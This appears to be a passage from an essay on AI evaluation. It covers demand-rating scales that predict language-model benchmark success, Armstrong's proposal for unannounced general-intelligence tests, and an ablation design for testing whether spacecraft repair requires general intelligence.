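A test of the claim is circular if researchers infer what a problem requires from who solved it. They can avoid this by rating the problem's demands first, then using the ratings to predict who will succeed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for AI models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

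Eighteen scales measure what a question demands, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. Suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A question about where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

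Five people rated a sample of questions and agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average, so the researchers used it to rate all 16,108 questions, which came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale and its surplus on the third is unlikely to help.

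For each model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Questions to predict | Correct ordering of such pairs |
|---|---|
| From the same tasks as in training | 84% |
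| From tasks left out of training | 81% |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 75% |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This seems to be the same measure, for which the paper gives 88% and 87%, so it doesn't mean 88% of individual predictions were right.

An appendix to the paper bears on whether the components of intelligence are all necessary or merely add up. The researchers turned the gap between ability and demand on each scale into a number between 0 and 1, then combined the numbers into a prediction without any training. An ordinary average treats the abilities as interchangeable, so a strength makes up for a weakness, while taking the smallest number treats them all as necessary. A formula with one adjustable setting, *r*, produces both rules and those in between.

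Suppose a question has only two demands, and a model's numbers are 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.1. The setting that predicted best among those the researchers report, *r* = 0.25, gives:

((0.9^0.25 + 0.1^0.25) ÷ 2)^4 ≈ 0.35

So a weakness did more harm than an average would suggest, but it did not always cause failure. This fits the gradual losses in the Schema experiment. However, the evidence for choosing between the theories is slight, because for GPT-4o this setting ordered 83% of the pairs correctly and the ordinary average ordered 80%.

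The method is promising because people can rate a problem before anyone attempts it. But the existing scales measure abilities such as reasoning, so testing the argument would require new scales for tools, skills and discipline. The researchers also found that a predictor that used only how unusual, how long and how easy to guess each question was still ordered 74% of pairs correctly. Much of a model's success on current benchmarks can therefore be predicted from features that have little to do with the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Ratings also can't replace experiments, because questions that demand a lot of logic may also demand something that no scale covers, and that may be why a model fails at them.

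### Tests that nobody announces

Developers can prepare even for a hidden test if they know what kind of test it is. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, proposes in the forum post *General intelligence test* to withhold this information too. He would not count passing the Turing test as proof of general intelligence if the developers had built the machine to pass it. He suggests defining a general intelligence as one that "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment", and testing it outside the area it was prepared for.

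The examiner would not reveal the test in advance and could change the rules halfway. A program built for conversation might be connected to a joystick and have to catch balls with a mechanical arm. A narrow program can catch balls, so success would be impressive only because nobody had prepared the conversation program for it. Armstrong thinks the particular task hardly matters, as long as it could have been anything. Only a general intelligence could be relied on beforehand to cope with whatever the examiner chose.

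One reader asked what "stupidly" means, and another suggested that it means failing to achieve a good part of one's explicit goals. A more serious difficulty is that people also do badly in unfamiliar surroundings, even ordinary ones. Someone who has never seen the code of a web page, for example, may be unable to find a typing error in it. Armstrong accepts that generality is a matter of degree and that his criteria are unfair to machines. Success at a long series of unannounced tasks is strong evidence that a machine has general intelligence, but failure at a few is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

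Armstrong's test is better suited to measuring general intelligence than to finding out which problems require it, because a specialist has no chance in a test that could be about anything. To test the claim that only general intelligence can repair spacecraft, researchers have to announce that the test will be about spacecraft, let a team of engineers build the best narrow repair program they can, and keep only the individual faults secret. They could then use Armstrong's test to establish how narrow the winning program is.

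### The most informative test

The sixteen-condition experiment would be the most informative, provided that outsiders write the faults after the solvers are complete. In a contest with a generalist, one clear success by a specialist can refute the "only" claim, but a loss may just mean that the specialist's designers lacked money or ideas. The ARC games and Armstrong's test measure how well a solver copes with novelty, but not what it relies on. Demand ratings suggest what a problem needs but can't establish it. Researchers can tell whether the components work as a whole or help separately only by removing them singly and together.

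AI agents would be the best solvers to start with, because researchers can copy them, reset their memory after each fault and run the 900 attempts without fatigue. Researchers could switch off the diagnostic software, the checking routine or the full sensor readings, and compare a model trained on the simulator with an otherwise identical one that wasn't. A narrow repair program could attempt the same faults with little extra work, which would also test the claim that only agents with general intelligence can solve them.

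The condition in which an agent has every component matters most for the bundle claim. Suppose the agent has passed a separate check on each component but still fails repeatedly at one fault. The researchers could then give it a hint, such as which chapter of the handbook applies. If it now succeeds, it already had the right method but hadn't recognised that the method fitted, like the students who knew the story of the general but didn't think of it when they read about the tumour.

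Whether that result would refute the bundle claim depends on what the researchers listed at the start. If they included the skill of recognising which method fits an unfamiliar fault, they must have tested the agent for it beforehand on other unfamiliar machines. If the agent passed that test but still needed the hint, that would be evidence that the skill doesn't carry over between machines, and that people who succeed rely on something else to recognise the right method. If the researchers left the skill out, the bundle was incomplete, and its defenders would have to add the skill and repeat the experiment with new faults.
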